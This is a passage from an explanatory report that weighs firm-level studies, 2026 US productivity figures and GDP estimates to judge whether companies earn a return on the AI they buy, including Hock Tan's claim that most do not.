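The last step may remove too much, because if a firm trained its staff because it was adopting AI, part of the gain from that training came from AI. The adoption data also come from 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence about the tokens that companies were buying in 2026.

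Firms that buy AI may also gain less from it than firms that build their own. Castellacci cites French research in which, after controlling for selection, a productivity advantage remained for firms that developed their own AI but not for those that bought it. This fits Hock Tan's complaint, which was about companies that buy AI. But the French data are from 2018, when companies were buying software that made predictions from their records rather than chatbots or agents.

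The gains also depend on how a firm uses AI. Siedschlag and Duran (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity*, followed Irish firms from 2013 to 2024 and matched adopters with similar firms that had not adopted. On average the gains were small, slow to arrive and short-lived. They were larger and lasted longer at firms that used AI for marketing, business administration or computer security. Castellacci cites another French study that also found gains from using AI for security, but slightly negative effects on sales and jobs when firms used it for administration. Uses that are profitable in one country may therefore not be profitable in another.

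### Slower hiring at Danish firms

The most recent payroll evidence points to a change large enough to affect profit. *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) studied about 4,000 Danish firms using records through 2025. It compared firms that first adopted AI in 2023 with firms of similar size in the same industry that never did, after removing each firm's pre-2023 growth trend. Within two years, adopters' employment was about 8% below its earlier trend, while average wages did not change.

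The adopters had mostly hired fewer people, especially people under 30, rather than laid anyone off. If the firm with 1,000 staff could do the same work with 80 fewer people, it would save $8 million a year, far more than its $1.2 million AI bill.

However, Bonin and colleagues do not report changes in output, and firms also hire less when sales are disappointing. They also assume that, without AI, each firm would have kept growing at its earlier pace, but a firm that had expanded quickly before 2023 might well have slowed down anyway.

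Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in employment at Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots. This result and the 8% from Bonin and colleagues may both be right, because the Bonin study covered AI adoption more broadly and had another year of data. But anyone who takes the 8% as proof of a return has to explain why Humlum and Vestergaard found no change.

None of these studies measured what each firm spent on AI and the profit it made from AI. To test Hock Tan's claim properly, researchers would have to combine each firm's AI spending with its financial accounts and follow the same firms for several years.

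### American productivity in 2026

National statistics cover every firm, including those researchers never survey. American labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026) put the forecast at 2.8% and the previous quarter's rate at 2.1%.

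An annual rate shows how much productivity would grow if the quarter's pace lasted all year. Productivity actually rose about 0.9% in the quarter. It rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

The latest year's 2.1% is well above the past decade's 1.4% average, which optimists use for comparison. But *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from The Economist published in The Nightly, gives a long-run average of about 2%, which would make the latest year ordinary.

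Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, makes the strongest case that AI is already raising national productivity. In February 2026 he argued that firms were moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it, as Ma (2026) reported in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. According to AllMind AI's summary of the article, he estimated that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the decade's average. He based this partly on revised figures that cut the number of jobs the economy had added that year from 584,000 to 181,000, since the same output from fewer workers means higher productivity.

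Before the official figures came out, The Economist had estimated only 1.9% for the same year. The revision removed 403,000 jobs, about 0.25% of American employment, so it probably explains only part of the difference.

Industry data give Brynjolfsson some support. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that productivity had grown faster in industries that used more AI, by a similar amount in Europe and the United States. It did not establish that AI was the cause. Software and finance firms, for instance, might adopt AI early but grow quickly for other reasons.

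Sceptics cite a different measure, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's estimate of total factor productivity, which adjusts for how hard firms work their existing staff and machines. It grew 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew about 2.5%, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. On these figures, workers produced more mainly because they had more equipment or because firms used people and machines more intensively, rather than because firms found better ways to work.

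That seriously weakens the claim that the gains have already arrived, though it doesn't rule out gains later. The J-curve theory predicts weak total factor productivity while firms are still investing in new processes. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) also expect wide adoption to come before a measurable national gain.

Brynjolfsson bet the economist Robert Gordon that American productivity growth would average more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here*, on the Geekway blog. But he could win for reasons other than AI, since the period began almost three years before ChatGPT came out.

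In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), Jason Furman reviewed the evidence and called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". This is a fair reading, because one strong quarter does not establish a trend, and the measure that comes closest to isolating better ways of working had barely moved by early 2026.

### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, before any customer benefits. If a company builds a data centre in Ohio for $10 billion and imports $7 billion of the equipment, the project adds about $3 billion to American GDP, whether or not anyone ever uses the machines.

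Furman estimated in November that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small relative to the investment because most of the money is spent on imports. Including the effect of the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. Josh Bivens explains in a briefing for the Economic Policy Institute that people spend more when their shares rise in value.

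Much larger estimates circulated in 2025. Fortune reported in October 2025 that Furman had calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American GDP growth in the first half of that year. He thought that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries make up perhaps half of the lost growth.

Neither the construction nor the spending by shareholders is evidence that companies benefited from the tokens they bought. Wasted tokens add little to GDP. If a bank pays an AI lab $1 million for tokens that turn out to be useless, the lab's sales rise by $1 million, but the bank's costs rise by the same amount and its output doesn't. Statisticians subtract what businesses buy from each other when they calculate GDP, so the two roughly cancel out. The economy can therefore grow quickly because of AI even if Hock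 Tan is right about most of the companies buying it.

### Large returns at a few firms

Some firms can also earn very large returns on AI when the national gain is small. In a hypothetical group of 100 firms of equal size, ten spend 2% of their output on AI and produce 10% more, an ROI of 400%. The other 90 spend 0.5% and gain nothing. Together the firms spend 0.65% of their output on AI and produce 1% more, so the group makes a net gain even though 90 of its firms lose money.

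If the gain were spread over three years, it would add about a third of a percentage point a year to productivity growth. That would be hard to see in figures that rose from 2.1% to 3.6% from one quarter to the next. The pattern is also plausible, since Furman guessed in July that perhaps 10% of firms had gained substantially.

Some of the winners' gains may come at other firms' expense. If half of the extra output at the ten firms replaced their rivals' sales, the national gain would be 0.5% rather than 1%, but the ten firms' accounts would look just as good. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (Agyekum, 2026) proposes a way to test for this with Canadian records. Agyekum also warns that later adopters may gain less than the first.

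Agyekum cites official figures showing that 19.2% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the second quarter of 2026, up from 12.2% a year earlier. A national average also includes the businesses that don't use AI this way, whereas Hock Tan was talking about companies that spend money on AI.
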